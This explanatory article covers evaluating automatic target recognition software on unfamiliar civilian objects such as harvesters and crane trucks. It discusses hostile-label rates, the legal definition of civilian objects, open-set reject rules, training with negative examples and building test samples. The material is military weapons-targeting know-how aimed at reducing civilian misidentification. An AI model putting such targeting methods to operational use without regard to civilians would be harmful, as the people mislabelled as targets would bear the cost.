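# Testing target recognition systems on civilian objects they were not trained on

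## What does it mean to test a target recogniser on unfamiliar civilian objects?

A target recogniser is software that finds objects in sensor data and gives each one a class label such as "tank" or "truck". Military literature calls the technology automatic target recognition, or ATR. Engineers train a recogniser on examples from a limited list of object classes, but in use the sensor records whatever is on the ground, and much of that is not on the list. Testing a recogniser on unfamiliar civilian objects means showing it kinds of object it was not trained on, such as farm machinery, drilling rigs, crane trucks and sheds, and counting how often it labels them as enemy equipment.

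A recogniser might be trained on images of tanks, armoured personnel carriers and cars, then flown over farmland, where its camera records a combine harvester, which is big, boxy and slow, with a long unloading pipe sticking out from its body. The right output is "none of these". The usual accuracy test contains only tanks, carriers and cars, so the recogniser could score perfectly on it without the evaluator learning how it responds to a harvester.

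### From sensor image to label

*Definitions and Performance Measures*, the opening chapter of a textbook on ATR, describes a basic design with two parts. A detector scans the whole image for spots that stand out from the background, and the software cuts out a small rectangle, the region of interest, around each one. A classifier then scores the rectangle for each of its classes, and in the simplest design the class with the highest score becomes the label. For the harvester, the scores might be 0.62 for tank, 0.27 for armoured carrier and 0.11 for car. The classifier would then label it "tank", and the scores would not show that it is a poor example of all three classes.

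A recogniser can answer "none of these" at more than one stage of this chain. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traces the classic radar version to Lincoln Laboratory in 1993. A fast prescreening stage discarded empty background, a discrimination stage removed natural clutter, and a classification stage named what was left. *Multinomial Pattern Matching* (Richards, 2020), a slide deck from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, shows nearly the same chain but adds a way to reject the input at each stage. The last stage rejects objects that reached the classifier but matched no stored target type well enough. A further step attaches probabilities to the remaining labels. Another Sandia slide deck labels its version of the chain "classic (obsolete)", so the chain is better read as a list of jobs a recogniser has to do than as a description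 of current products.

The harvester is unlikely to be rejected at the early exits. Clutter filters are designed to remove rocks, bushes and warm patches of ground but let vehicles through, so a harvester, as a large metal vehicle, will tend to pass just as a tank does. Whether it is mistaken for a target then depends on the classifier and any reject rule its designers have added (a score and a threshold for declining to give any known label).

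A test result also depends on how much of the chain is tested. According to the textbook chapter, evaluators can measure the detector and the classifier separately or treat the whole recogniser as a black box. Suppose the detector passes 80% of harvesters to the classifier, and the classifier labels a quarter of those as tanks. A test of the classifier on ready-cut rectangles would give an error rate of 25%, while a test of the whole recogniser on full images would give 0.8 × 0.25, or 20%. Both figures are correct, but readers need to know which one is being reported.

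Three sensors supply most of the images in this field. A visible-light camera records the light that surfaces reflect. A thermal infrared camera records the heat radiation that surfaces give off, so a running engine appears bright, while a panel at the same temperature as the field behind it may not show up at all. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends out microwave pulses from a moving platform and combines the echoes along its path into an image of how strongly each patch of the scene reflects them. SAR works at night and in nearly all weather, but its images are hard to read by eye. Richards notes that a small change in viewing angle can greatly change a vehicle's radar image, while its optical image stays fairly stable. A harvester that looks nothing like a tank in a camera image may therefore look quite like one in a radar image taken from some directions, and a test with one sensor is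 weak evidence of how a recogniser will perform with another.

### Known classes, negative classes and unfamiliar objects

Most tests of classifiers are closed-set tests, in which every object belongs to a known class, meaning one the recogniser was trained to name. Known classes can be hostile, such as tanks, or civilian, such as cars. An open-set test adds unfamiliar objects, whose types were absent from training. *A Survey on Open Set Recognition* (Mahdavi and Carvalho, 2021) explains that a conventional classifier always returns the most likely class from its fixed list, so it is bound to misclassify an unfamiliar object. An open-set recogniser has a harder task because it must distinguish the known classes from one another and also reject everything else. The related task of out-of-distribution detection involves deciding only whether an input comes from a different source than the training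 data, without naming its class.

Engineers can train the recogniser on the harvester too, and they often do something similar by including a negative class, which is a non-target class that the recogniser learns to reject. But once harvesters are in the training set they are no longer unfamiliar, and a good result on them is little evidence of how the recogniser will handle the crane truck. Mahdavi and Carvalho regard it as prohibitive to anticipate and train on every possible unknown.

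*The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection* (Flynn, Ebersole and Zelnio, 2025) describes a radar experiment that divided the classes in one collection of targets into three roles. Ten classes were "mission targets", which the models had to identify. Three were "in-library confusers", which the models were trained to reject under the single label −1. The remaining classes were "out-of-library confusers", which appeared only in the test. The system also returned −1 when its internal signal for a test image fell below a threshold. An object's role therefore depends on the training list, and the same vehicle can be a target in one experiment and an unfamiliar object in another.

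Military papers have their own words for most of this. The table matches them to the terms used here.

| Military term | Term used here | What it means for the harvester |
|---|---|---|
| Mission target | Known class, normally a hostile one | The recogniser can name it; "tank" is one, "harvester" is not |
| In-library confuser | Negative class | Harvesters were in the training set, marked for rejection |
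| Out-of-library object or confuser | Unfamiliar object | No harvester was in the training set |
| Forced decision | No reject rule | The label has to be tank, carrier or car |
| Out-of-library label | Rejection | No known label, because the object resembles nothing in training |
| Non-declaration | Withheld label | No label, because the object resembles two or more classes |

*Combat Identification with Synthetic Aperture Radar, Out-Of-Library Identification, and Non-Declarations*, a research project on radar images, distinguishes the last two rows, which are easy to confuse. It marks an object as out-of-library if the object is unlike anything in training, and declines to declare one that resembles several known objects. The difference matters for civilians because a recogniser that declines only when two classes score closely will still label the harvester a tank if "tank" scores far higher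 than every other class.

The textbook chapter defines a "confuser" as a target-like object that testers deliberately include in an experiment to see whether it confuses the recogniser. Some confusers are civilian objects, such as the lumber and farm tools that one programme for spotting armed people on foot used as confusers for large weapons. Many others are military vehicles that are not on the target list. A high rejection rate for confusers therefore does not by itself show that a recogniser rejects civilian objects.

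### What makes a test object civilian

The law defines civilian objects by exclusion and gives testers no list to draw from. The governing text is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions on the conduct of war. In the International Committee of the Red Cross's edition, *Additional Protocol I of 1977* (1977), Article 52(1) defines civilian objects as "all objects which are not military objectives". Under Article 52(2), a military objective must contribute effectively to military action through its "nature, location, purpose or use", and destroying, capturing or neutralising it, in whole or in part, must offer "a definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time. An object that fails either condition is civilian.

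Sassòli and Cameron (2006), in *The Protection of Civilian Objects*, recount that a commission of jurists drew up a list of permissible bombing targets in 1923 and that the Red Cross proposed another in 1956. Neither became binding law. The drafters of the 1977 treaty chose a flexible definition instead. Sassòli and Cameron think the drafters had little choice, since an object becomes a military objective because of its use or potential use, not its intrinsic character. They write that civilian objects "cannot be positively defined".

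The definition applies beyond the treaty's members. The encyclopedia entry *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions* counts 175 ratifications by June 2025. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it. Sassòli and Cameron argue that Article 52(2) reflects customary law, which binds states even if they have not joined the treaty. Diakonia's legal guide, *Principle of distinction protection of people and objects*, applies the definition to both international and non-international conflicts.

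The word "use" is awkward for a tester. A covered farm truck may carry wheat one day and artillery shells the next, when it may well be a lawful target, but it looks the same from the air on both days. "Purpose" is harder still, since an image can hardly show what an owner intends to do with a shed. Sassòli and Cameron add that membership of the two categories is "neither fixed nor irreversible". The label "civilian" therefore has to come from a record of what the object was doing when the sensor recorded it, which test engineers call ground truth, because nobody can reliably read the label off the image. An evaluator who hires a harvester and has it driven around a test site has that record, but one who collects overhead pictures of a war zone often doesn't.

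An object's type also doesn't always determine whether it may lawfully be attacked. The textbook chapter counts "technicals", commercial vehicles fitted with weapons, among modern targets, and raises the question of a military vehicle that stands as decoration at an armoury. A recogniser that labels the decorative tank "tank" has named the type correctly, yet attacking it might offer no military advantage. Sassòli and Cameron doubt that such a tank counts as a civilian object, but say that attacking it would be unlawful. This is a serious problem for anyone who treats labels as targets, but it differs from the harvester's because the recogniser had been trained to recognise tanks.

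Evaluators can count an object as civilian when its type exists for civilian work and they have good grounds to believe it had no military role when it was imaged. They can put objects of uncertain use in a separate group or leave them out. This rule is for labelling objects in experiments and cannot settle whether anyone may attack a particular truck, which also depends on the legal rule on doubt and the legal duty to verify targets.

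Test designers can put some objects in a "don't care" class, whose members have no effect on the score. The textbook chapter mentions this as a way to avoid some scoring questions, such as whether detecting the civilian twin of a military truck should count as a success or a false alarm. That may be reasonable for a buyer who mainly wants to know how many enemy trucks the system finds. It would defeat the purpose here, though, because the results would leave out the errors that matter to the civilian truck's driver.

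### The hostile-label rate

The quantity of interest is the hostile-label rate, the share of unfamiliar civilian objects that receive a hostile label:

hostile-label rate = unfamiliar civilian objects with a hostile label ÷ all unfamiliar civilian objects in the test

The numerator and denominator of the false alarm rate both need a unit, such as images or object types. Suppose a test has 110 images of harvesters and ten images of each of nine other object types. The recogniser labels every harvester "tank" and rejects everything else. The false alarm rate is 55% (110 of 200) if we count images, but 10% (one of ten) if we count object types.

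Testers also need to define "hostile label", preferably before the test. A label such as "T-72" names a type of tank that more than one army may own, and it becomes hostile only because the user treats it as hostile. Some recognisers use a tree of labels, from coarse to fine, with an "other" at each level. For a harvester, "vehicle" is not a hostile label, but "other main battle tank" is, even though it sounds like a refusal to classify.

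Many papers instead report the acceptance rate, which is the share of unfamiliar objects that receive any known label. If the recogniser calls the harvester a car, it has accepted an unfamiliar object without giving it a hostile label. For the same set of civilian objects, the hostile-label rate can therefore never exceed the acceptance rate, and it may be much lower. Richards's slides show how a published figure can differ from the hostile-label rate for civilian objects. The recogniser was trained on four military vehicles and tested on a fifth, the ZSU-23. It rejected 90.8% of the images and gave one of the four labels to the other 9.2%. Since all four known classes were military, every acceptance was also a hostile label. But the ZSU-23 is itself a military vehicle, so the 9.2% does not directly measure how often the recogniser would label a harvester as hostile.

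The hostile-label rate also does not give the chance that a particular hostile label is wrong, which depends on how many real targets and other objects are in the area. Similarly, according to the Sandia deck on the older radar chain, the recogniser cannot calculate its confidence correctly unless someone knows the ratio of targets to confusers.

Even when the fraction is well defined, an evaluator has to choose which objects to test. A random sample needs a list to draw from, and the legal definition doesn't provide one. The choice can greatly affect the result. The same software may have a rate near zero on a test full of garden sheds and small hatchbacks, but a high rate on one full of tracked excavators and crane trucks.

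The other difficulty is generalising from the objects in the test to all the others. A recogniser may reject the harvester, the crane truck and the drilling rig in every image of a careful test and still label a concrete mixer as a missile launcher. *Automatic target recognition (ATR) evaluation theory* (2000), a survey of test methods, contrasted ATR with tasks such as reading printed characters, where developers know the boundaries of the problem well. The textbook chapter treats a measured probability as a description of performance on one database, which predicts future performance only so far as future data resemble that database. It also warns that error bounds from a closed experiment do not carry over to the "infinitely varying real world".

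## Why would a recogniser call an unfamiliar object hostile, and how can it decline to?

The classifier in a modern recogniser is usually a neural network. It reduces an image to a list of numbers called features, then uses them to compute one raw score, or logit, for each known class. A last step called softmax converts the raw scores into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zₖ is the raw score for class k, and the sum runs over all the known classes. The probabilities always add up to 1, and the formula has no term for "something else". Softmax therefore divides all the probability for a harvester among tank, armoured carrier and car, however little the harvester resembles any of them.

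Suppose a harvester gets raw scores of 4.0 for tank, 1.0 for carrier and 0.5 for car. (The scores for harvesters and tanks in this section are invented.) The exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1.6, so "tank" gets a probability of 54.6 out of about 59, or 0.93. A real tank that scores 9, 5 and 5 gets 0.96. If the designer accepts any label with a probability of at least 0.9, the system labels both objects as tanks. A threshold of 0.95 would separate these two images, but it would also reject a real tank that scored 9, 5.5 and 5.5. The highest raw scores are much further apart, at 4 for the harvester and 9 for both tanks, so a threshold of 6 on the highest score would reject the harvester and accept the tanks.

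Softmax loses this information because it depends only on the differences between scores. Adding 5 to each of the harvester's scores would leave its probabilities unchanged. The harvester's best score leads the next by 3 and the tank's leads by 4, which is why their probabilities are so similar. The 0.93 is best read as the chance that the object is a tank if it has to be one of the three.

The exponential in the softmax also turns a modest lead in one class's score into high confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise into a network trained on handwritten digits. Its average confidence in the digit it chose was 91%.

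Whether the wrong label is a hostile one depends on the training list. Training rewards any feature that separates the known classes from one another. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that has learned only to tell trucks from cars. Such a network may confidently call a dog a truck if the dog shares the features that set trucks apart from cars. If cars are the only civilian vehicles on a recogniser's list, being large and boxy is a good sign of a military vehicle, so the recogniser may label a harvester as military. Adding buses and lorries to the list might lead it to mislabel the harvester as one of those instead.

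### Labels that reach beyond the training data

Classifiers that don't use softmax can have the same problem, because a classifier usually assigns a label to every possible combination of features, including combinations far from anything in its training data. For example, suppose a toy recogniser measures only length. Its training cars are 4 to 5 metres long and its training tanks 6 to 8 metres, so it puts the boundary at 5.5 metres, halfway between the longest car and the shortest tank. It then labels anything longer than that a tank, including a 12-metre crane truck.

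Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2013), in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, call the region far from known data "open space". They define the open space risk of a recogniser f, for one class, as a ratio:

R(f) = ∫ f(x) dx over O ÷ ∫ f(x) dx over B

The function f(x) is 1 where the recogniser assigns the class and 0 elsewhere. O is the open space that gets the label, and B is a large ball containing both O and the training examples of the class. The ratio is therefore the share of the labelled region that lies far from any of those examples.

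In the toy example, suppose we consider lengths up to 25.5 metres and count anything within half a metre of the training tanks' range as near. The "tank" region spans 20 metres, of which 17 are open space, so the risk is 0.85. A second boundary at 9.5 metres would cut the region to 4 metres, of which 1 is open space. The risk would fall to 0.25, and the recogniser would reject the crane truck.

Scheirer and colleagues built the 1-vs-set machine on this principle. An ordinary linear classifier separates dogs from frogs and birds with a single plane and labels everything on the dogs' side "dog", including a raccoon. The 1-vs-set machine adds a second plane and positions the two to minimise a weighted sum of open space risk and errors on the training data. Mahdavi and Carvalho note that classifiers without such a limit treat distance from the boundary as evidence for the label, so an object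 unlike anything in training can be labelled with very high confidence.

In the toy example, the recogniser still labels a 7-metre harvester a tank, with or without the second boundary. Limiting open space risk helps only with objects whose measurements are far from the training data, so it does nothing for an object that measures the same as a tank. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) observes that the definition also leaves open how to measure distance and in which space. Much of the later work on reject rules proposes different answers to that question.

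### Rules for rejecting an input

The score in a reject rule should be higher for known objects than for unfamiliar ones. Engineers can add the rules below to a finished classifier without retraining it. In the table, φ is the image's list of features, μₖ is the average feature list for class k, and S is a matrix that records how the features normally vary within a class.

| Rule | Score | What an input needs in order to pass |
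|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | maxₖ pₖ | One class well ahead of the rest |
| Maximum logit | maxₖ zₖ | At least one high raw score |
| Energy | log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) | High raw scores taken together |
| Mahalanobis distance | −minₖ (φ − μₖ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (φ − μₖ) | Features near a class average, allowing for normal variation |
| Nearest neighbours | −(distance from φ to its m-th nearest training image) | Features near those of at least m training images |
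| OpenMax | Probabilities recalculated with an added "unknown" class | Features no further from the class average than usual, and a clear winner |

Maximum softmax is the simplest rule and the usual baseline. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it despite their result with random noise, because unfamiliar inputs tended to get lower probabilities than familiar ones even when both were high. But it can reject good examples of known classes. Suppose a recogniser was trained on cars and two similar types of tank, and a real tank scores 9.0 for one type, 8.8 for the other and 2.0 for car. Its highest probability is only 0.55, so the rule rejects it, although the only doubt is about which type of tank it is.

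*Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) proposed the maximum logit rule for this reason. It compared the rule with maximum softmax using AUROC, the probability that a rule scores a random familiar image above a random unfamiliar one, where 0.5 is chance. For a network trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene, the average AUROC rose from 0.76 with maximum softmax to 0.86 with maximum logit. The largest gain was on computer-generated blobs, from 0.72 to 0.98. On real photographs of 69 kinds of scene absent from training, which is the test closest to a harvester among tanks, AUROC rose only from 0.61 to 0.64.

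Softmax training doesn't guarantee that an unfamiliar object will have low raw scores, because the training objective also depends only on the differences between scores. The rule relies on an observed tendency: unfamiliar objects tend to produce smaller features, which generally produce smaller raw scores. In *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018) trained a network on handwritten digits and measured the magnitude of its feature vector. The average was 95 for digits and 32 for characters from the Devanagari script, which the network had never seen.

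The energy rule usually gives scores close to the maximum logit, because the largest exponential makes up most of the sum. The harvester scores 4.08 and the tank 9.04, compared with 4 and 9 under maximum logit. The two rules differ more when many classes have similar scores. An object that scored 5 for each of ten tank types would have an energy score of 7.3 and pass a threshold of 6, but its maximum logit of 5 would fail. Papers often define energy with the opposite sign, so that low energy means familiar.

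The Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour rules use the features themselves. Mahalanobis distance adjusts for how much each feature varies. Suppose two features vary independently among tanks, one with a variance of 4 and the other 0.25. An object that differs from the average tank by 2 on only the first feature has a squared distance of 2² ÷ 4, or 1, while one that differs by 2 on only the second has a squared distance of 2² ÷ 0.25, or 16. The Mahalanobis rule assumes that each class forms a single cloud around its average. The nearest-neighbour rule doesn't, so it may suit radar, where the same tank can look very different from the front and from the side, but it requires the system to keep the training features for comparison.

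OpenMax, the method that Bendale and Boult introduced, tries to estimate how unusual a distance is for the class in question:

1. For each class, average the network's outputs over the training images that it classified correctly. Bendale and Boult used the raw scores for this; some later versions use the features.
2. Measure the distance of each of those images from the average and keep only the largest distances. Bendale and Boult kept 20 per class.
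3. Fit a Weibull distribution to them. Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large or small values, supports this choice for the tail of a set of distances.
4. For a new image at distance d from the average of a high-scoring class, calculate the probability that it is an outlier: w = 1 − exp(−((d − τ) ÷ λ)^κ). The fit supplies the shift τ, the scale λ and the shape κ.
5. Remove a share of the class's raw score according to w, with less weight for lower-ranked classes, and give what was removed to a new class called "unknown".
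6. Apply softmax to the revised scores. Reject the image if "unknown" wins or if the winning probability is below a threshold.

If w is 0.9 for the harvester's "tank" score and we revise only that score, "tank" drops from 4.0 to 0.4 and the 3.6 removed goes to "unknown". Softmax then gives "unknown" a probability of 0.86 and "tank" 0.04.

Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on 80,000 images, using a network trained on 1,000 classes of photograph. OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly than maximum softmax with the best threshold, or about 4% of the test. Nearly a fifth of the images were artificial patterns made to fool the network, which OpenMax was especially good at rejecting, so the gain on ordinary unfamiliar objects may be smaller. OpenMax was also unlikely to reject an unfamiliar class that was only a fine-grained variant of a known one, so it might not reject a tracked military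 carrier rebuilt as a fire engine.

All of these rules need a threshold, which engineers often set using images of known classes, for example so that 95% of those images pass. This limits how many real tanks the system rejects, but not how many harvesters it accepts. Li and colleagues applied such a threshold to 14 networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Rules based on class scores accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar images on average.

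### Training with negative examples

If the network produces the same features for a harvester and a tank, no rule applied to those features can separate the two. Engineers can try to change the features by training the network on examples of negative classes (negatives).

The oldest way to let a recogniser decline is to add a garbage class, an extra output for "none of these", so that softmax no longer has to divide all the probability among the known classes. If the harvester's score for the garbage class is 6, the probability assigned to "tank" falls from 0.93 to 0.12. Dhamija and colleagues note that this approach assumes the negatives in training represent everything the network will have to reject. It also pushes all the negatives into one region of feature space, although a harvester and a shed may have little in common.

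Dhamija and colleagues proposed two alternatives that need no extra output. Both change the loss, the quantity that training tries to minimise. The entropic open-set loss is the ordinary one for an image of known class c, but for a negative it averages over all K known classes:

- known image: −log p_c
- negative: −(1/K) Σₖ log pₖ

The second expression is smallest when every class gets the same probability, 1/K. With three classes, a harvester used as a negative would have a loss of 2.24 at its original probabilities and 1.10 if all three were one third. Training therefore pushes the network towards giving negatives equal probabilities across the classes.

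The objectosphere loss adds a penalty based on the length of the feature vector, ‖φ‖:

- known image: λ × max(ξ − ‖φ‖, 0)²
- negative: λ × ‖φ‖²

This pushes the features of negatives towards zero and those of known images to a length of at least ξ. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the final layer has no constant terms, features of zero give every class a raw score of zero, and so equal probabilities.

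The following results come from two of their experiments. In the first, the network learned digits, with Latin letters as negatives, and was then tested on Devanagari characters. In the second, it learned ten classes of small photographs, with some other classes as negatives, and was then tested on classes it had not seen. The figures are the share of known images that the network classified correctly when the threshold let through 1% of the unfamiliar ones.

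| Training method | Digits against Devanagari | Photographs against unfamiliar classes |
|---|---|---|
| Known classes only | 7.8% | 23.4% |
| Garbage class | 75.3% | 34.3% |
| Entropic open-set loss | 95.8% | 35.0% |
| Objectosphere loss | 96.6% | 36.0% |

Training on negatives helped in both experiments, but on photographs even the objectosphere network correctly identified just over a third of the known images. Multiplying its probabilities by the feature length raised that share to 43.3%. A buyer who wanted so few false acceptances would have to give up most of the correct identifications.

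The choice of negatives also mattered. When Dhamija and colleagues trained the digit network with letters as negatives, it learned to reject photographs, but training it with photographs did not teach it to reject letters. By analogy, cranes and excavators should be more useful negatives for a tank recogniser than pictures of cats.

However, training on negatives that closely resemble a target can make a recogniser worse. van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues (2026), in *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition*, found that losses which shrink the features of negatives also shrink those of similar known classes. In one experiment with negatives that resembled the digits 1 and 9, networks trained with these losses correctly identified 58% to 89% of the 1s, depending on the loss and the reject rule, but over 96% of most other digits. On large sets of photographs,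 when the negatives were similar to known classes, the objectosphere loss performed worse than training without negatives. The older garbage class method did best there, especially when combined with a reject rule that takes feature length into account. Small tests had favoured the newer losses, so a designer who relied on those tests could have got a worse recogniser.

Even with good negatives, a network may learn to reject little else. In *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques*, Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues (2024) trained networks on three sets of known classes and negatives. Most methods worked well on new images of the negative classes but tended to do poorly on classes absent from training, especially those similar to the known ones.

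Getting suitable negatives is a practical problem. Sisti and Bennette (2022), in *Open-set recognition for automatic target recognition*, compared ways of obtaining examples from outside the training classes and made recommendations for overhead imagery and SAR. Bisgin and colleagues describe several options from the wider literature: borrowing real images from other collections, blending the features of two known classes, or generating artificial images. With military sensors, a network trained on borrowed images may learn to reject a different camera or background instead of a different object. Blends and artificial images are easy to make, but a mixture of a tank and a car may not look much like a harvester.

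*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), a survey, reports that detectors trained on labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar inputs tend to outperform those trained without them, but need complete, relevant and accurate data to work well. Scheirer and colleagues quote an earlier paper's remark that "each negative example is negative in its own way", and civilian objects are too varied for a training set to cover them all.

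### Do the rules detect unfamiliar objects?

Li and colleagues argue that no adjustment of these rules can fix their basic fault. The designer wants to know whether an object belongs to a class outside the training list, but rules based on class scores measure whether the network is unsure which known label to choose, and rules based on features measure whether the features are unusual. Both measures correlate with unfamiliarity, but imperfectly. *Learning and the Unknown*, a survey of open-world recognition, makes the same point ("uncertain is not unknown") about rules based on class scores.

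In their simplest demonstration, Li and colleagues trained a network on photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and it classified about 95% of test images correctly. When they then showed it dogs, the features almost entirely overlapped with those for cats, since training had never required the network to tell the two apart. The Mahalanobis rule separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. A recogniser trained to distinguish tanks from cars and aircraft could have the same trouble with harvesters, and its accuracy on the classes it was trained on would not reveal the problem.

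To find out how much of the problem lies in the features, Li and colleagues built what they call an oracle. They trained a simple linear classifier on features from four ImageNet-trained networks to separate familiar from unfamiliar images, using labelled examples of both. When tested on images held back from its training, the oracle still could not cleanly separate the harder unfamiliar sets from the familiar images. Li and colleagues treat the remaining error as irreducible for any rule that uses those features. This is a little too strong, because a more flexible classifier might find differences that a linear one misses. Still, the result suggests that ordinary reject rules using these features will also struggle, since they would not have the oracle's labels.

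The features also contained useful information that the rules did not use. Li and colleagues selected the combinations of features that best separated a particular unfamiliar set, and calculated Mahalanobis distance from those alone. AUROC rose by more than ten percentage points on average. But the useful features differed between unfamiliar sets, and those that helped with one set made the rule worse on pictures of textures and on pictures of plants and animals. This suggests that features chosen because they help identify harvesters as unfamiliar could make a recogniser worse at doing the same for crane trucks. To choose features well, the designer would need to know in advance which unfamiliar objects the recogniser would encounter.

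Rules based on class scores also had trouble telling ambiguous images from unfamiliar ones. Some ImageNet photographs show several known objects, so the network is reasonably unsure which label to give. The rules separated these photographs from unfamiliar images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Networks were also as confident about images of striped textures, which were not a known class, as they were about familiar images. A recogniser using such a rule might therefore reject a tank half hidden behind a car as unfamiliar, or accept a harvester as a known object.

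Li and colleagues also tested several proposed remedies:

- **Combining rules.** Adding a feature-based score to a class-based one helped in some tests but gave no consistent advantage. Where the features overlap, both scores fail.
- **Outlier exposure.** This trains the network to be unsure about negatives, much as the entropic open-set loss does. It improved detection on most sets of unfamiliar classes. However, it cut accuracy by over ten percentage points on altered versions of known objects. In a recogniser, that could mean failing to identify tanks in dust or snow.
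- **A garbage class.** They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as negatives. It learned to reject bottles and cans, which resemble cups. It could not reliably reject hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.
- **Measuring the network's uncertainty about its own parameters.** This uncertainty shrinks as training data accumulate, even though the world contains as many unfamiliar objects as before. In their experiment, more data made detection worse.
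- **Larger networks.** These learned more useful features, but slowly. With the largest network they tried, the oracle's error on a difficult set was still over 5%, and ordinary rules did worse than the oracle.

An alternative is to abandon classifiers and model the familiar images directly, treating improbable images as unfamiliar. This can also fail, because whether an image is more likely to have come from another source depends partly on what that source produces. In one test, detection of unfamiliar data improved steadily as researchers worsened the model's fit to the familiar data.

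The best reply to these objections is that the rules reduce errors in many tests, whatever they measure. Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline separated ten classes of small photographs from pictures of unrelated scenes with an AUROC of 0.95. For a harder comparison, Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, removed one class at a time from a collection of scanned documents, retrained the network, and tested it on the missing class. Over four such classes, the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour rules had AUROCs between 0.85 and 0.94. A classifier trained with the answers reached 0.96 to 0.99, so the ordinary rules fell short of what was possible but did far better than chance. An engineer who leaves out a reject rule because it has no guarantee would lose real protection.

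I think a designer can accept this reply and still have no answer for the next unfamiliar object.

The rules that worked on documents nearly failed when Balachandran repeated the experiment with messages from internet discussion groups. For a missing group about Macintosh hardware, every rule scored between 0.51 and 0.60, while a classifier trained with the answers reached 0.88. Most of the information needed to recognise the group was present, but the rules could not extract it without examples.

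A rule can also score misleadingly well on average across many unfamiliar objects if most of them are easy to reject. The rules are weakest on objects that share the features the network uses to identify its targets, and those are the civilian objects the network is most likely to label hostile.

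## Which civilian objects should go into the test?

The hostile-label rate depends so much on which objects are tested that an evaluator needs a clear aim. One aim is to estimate how often the recogniser would mislabel civilian objects in use, which requires a sample of the objects the weapon would encounter. Another is to find out which objects it mislabels, which requires testing the objects most likely to be mislabelled, however rare they are. A single test set can't serve both aims well.

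### Estimating a rate or finding failures

Suppose a district contains 1,000 civilian machines, of which 900 are ordinary cars and vans and 100 are unusual machines such as harvesters and cranes. An evaluator picks the 40 machines that look most like military equipment, and the recogniser labels ten of them hostile. The error rate among those 40 is 25%, but this is a poor estimate of the rate for the district, because the evaluator picked machines that were likely to fail. A more skilful evaluator would have got a higher figure from the same recogniser. The test shows only that at least ten of the district's 1,000 machines, or 1%, can get a hostile label. If the evaluator had found no failures, the test would not have established even a minimum, since the evaluator may have picked the wrong machines.

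Stratified sampling lets an evaluator test unusual vehicles heavily and still estimate how often the recogniser would label the district's vehicles as hostile. The evaluator draws vehicles at random from each group, then weights each group's result by its share of the district's vehicles. Suppose the evaluator draws 20 of the 900 ordinary vehicles and 40 of the 100 unusual ones, and the recogniser labels none of the ordinary vehicles and ten of the unusual ones as hostile. The raw share is 10 out of 60, or 17%, but the weighted rate is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.25, or 2.5%. The weighting works only because every vehicle had a known chance of selection, so it can't be applied to the results of a failure search.

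A random sample can also be tiny compared with what it represents. *System Comparison Procedures for Automatic Target Recognition Systems* (Catlin, 1997) describes the testing of MSTAR, an American radar recogniser whose public images later became the field's standard dataset. Its designers meant it to handle over 160 billion combinations of target and conditions, but the evaluators tested it on about 300 images, chosen "randomly" (the quotation marks are Catlin's). A truly random 300 would give a fair estimate of average performance but would miss almost all of the combinations in which the system fails.

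Testers usually rely on their own judgement about what might fool the software, but researchers are trying to automate part of the search for failures. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) used models that relate images to text to sort a classifier's test images into groups of similar images and describe each group in words. On photographs of dogs, the classifier was 71% accurate on a group of cluttered, blurry pictures, compared with 90% overall. On vehicles cropped from three videos from Ukraine, the groups largely followed the individual videos, so the researchers learned little that they couldn't have got from the file records. The method also works only on images the tester already has, so it might reveal that a recogniser fails on harvesters in snow, but only if somebody had included harvesters in the test.

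### Listing what the weapon would meet

A sampling frame is the list that a random sample comes from. An evaluator can build an approximate one for a single region and season by combining several sources.

| Source | What it is good for | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle registers | Counts of road vehicles by make, model and weight | Machines that stay off the road, unregistered vehicles, equipment fitted after registration |
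| Farm and construction fleets | Specialised machines, with their dimensions | Old machines on small farms, private and borrowed machines |
| Overhead imagery | Anything standing in the open, including sheds and tanks | Objects under roofs or trees, objects out of season, exact types |
| Field surveys | Home-made and modified objects as people use them | Dangerous or remote places, objects too rare to turn up in a few days |

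A register may be wrong about an object it does include. It may list a truck with a drilling rig as an ordinary truck because the owner added the rig later. It doesn't list buildings or shelters, and a map of permanent buildings won't show a shelter that a family put up last week.

Home-made and modified objects are the worst gap, since they have no manufacturer, model number or dealer. For example, *BMD-45* (2026), a dataset of images from Indian traffic cameras, sorts vehicles into 14 classes and puts agricultural, specialised and unconventional ones together under "Other". This is reasonable for managing traffic, but it merges the objects that matter most here. *HeteroTraffic*, another traffic dataset, does have separate classes for local vehicles. These include the power tiller, a two-wheeled tractor, and the bhotbhoti, a home-built vehicle with a small diesel engine that an evaluator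 would not find in manufacturers' catalogues.

Comparing sources gives a rough idea of how many objects the registers and fleet lists miss. Suppose surveyors visit randomly chosen places in the district and record 200 machines, of which 150 also appear in the registers and lists. These sources then cover about three quarters of what the surveyors could see. The other 50 machines show what kinds of object the sources leave out.

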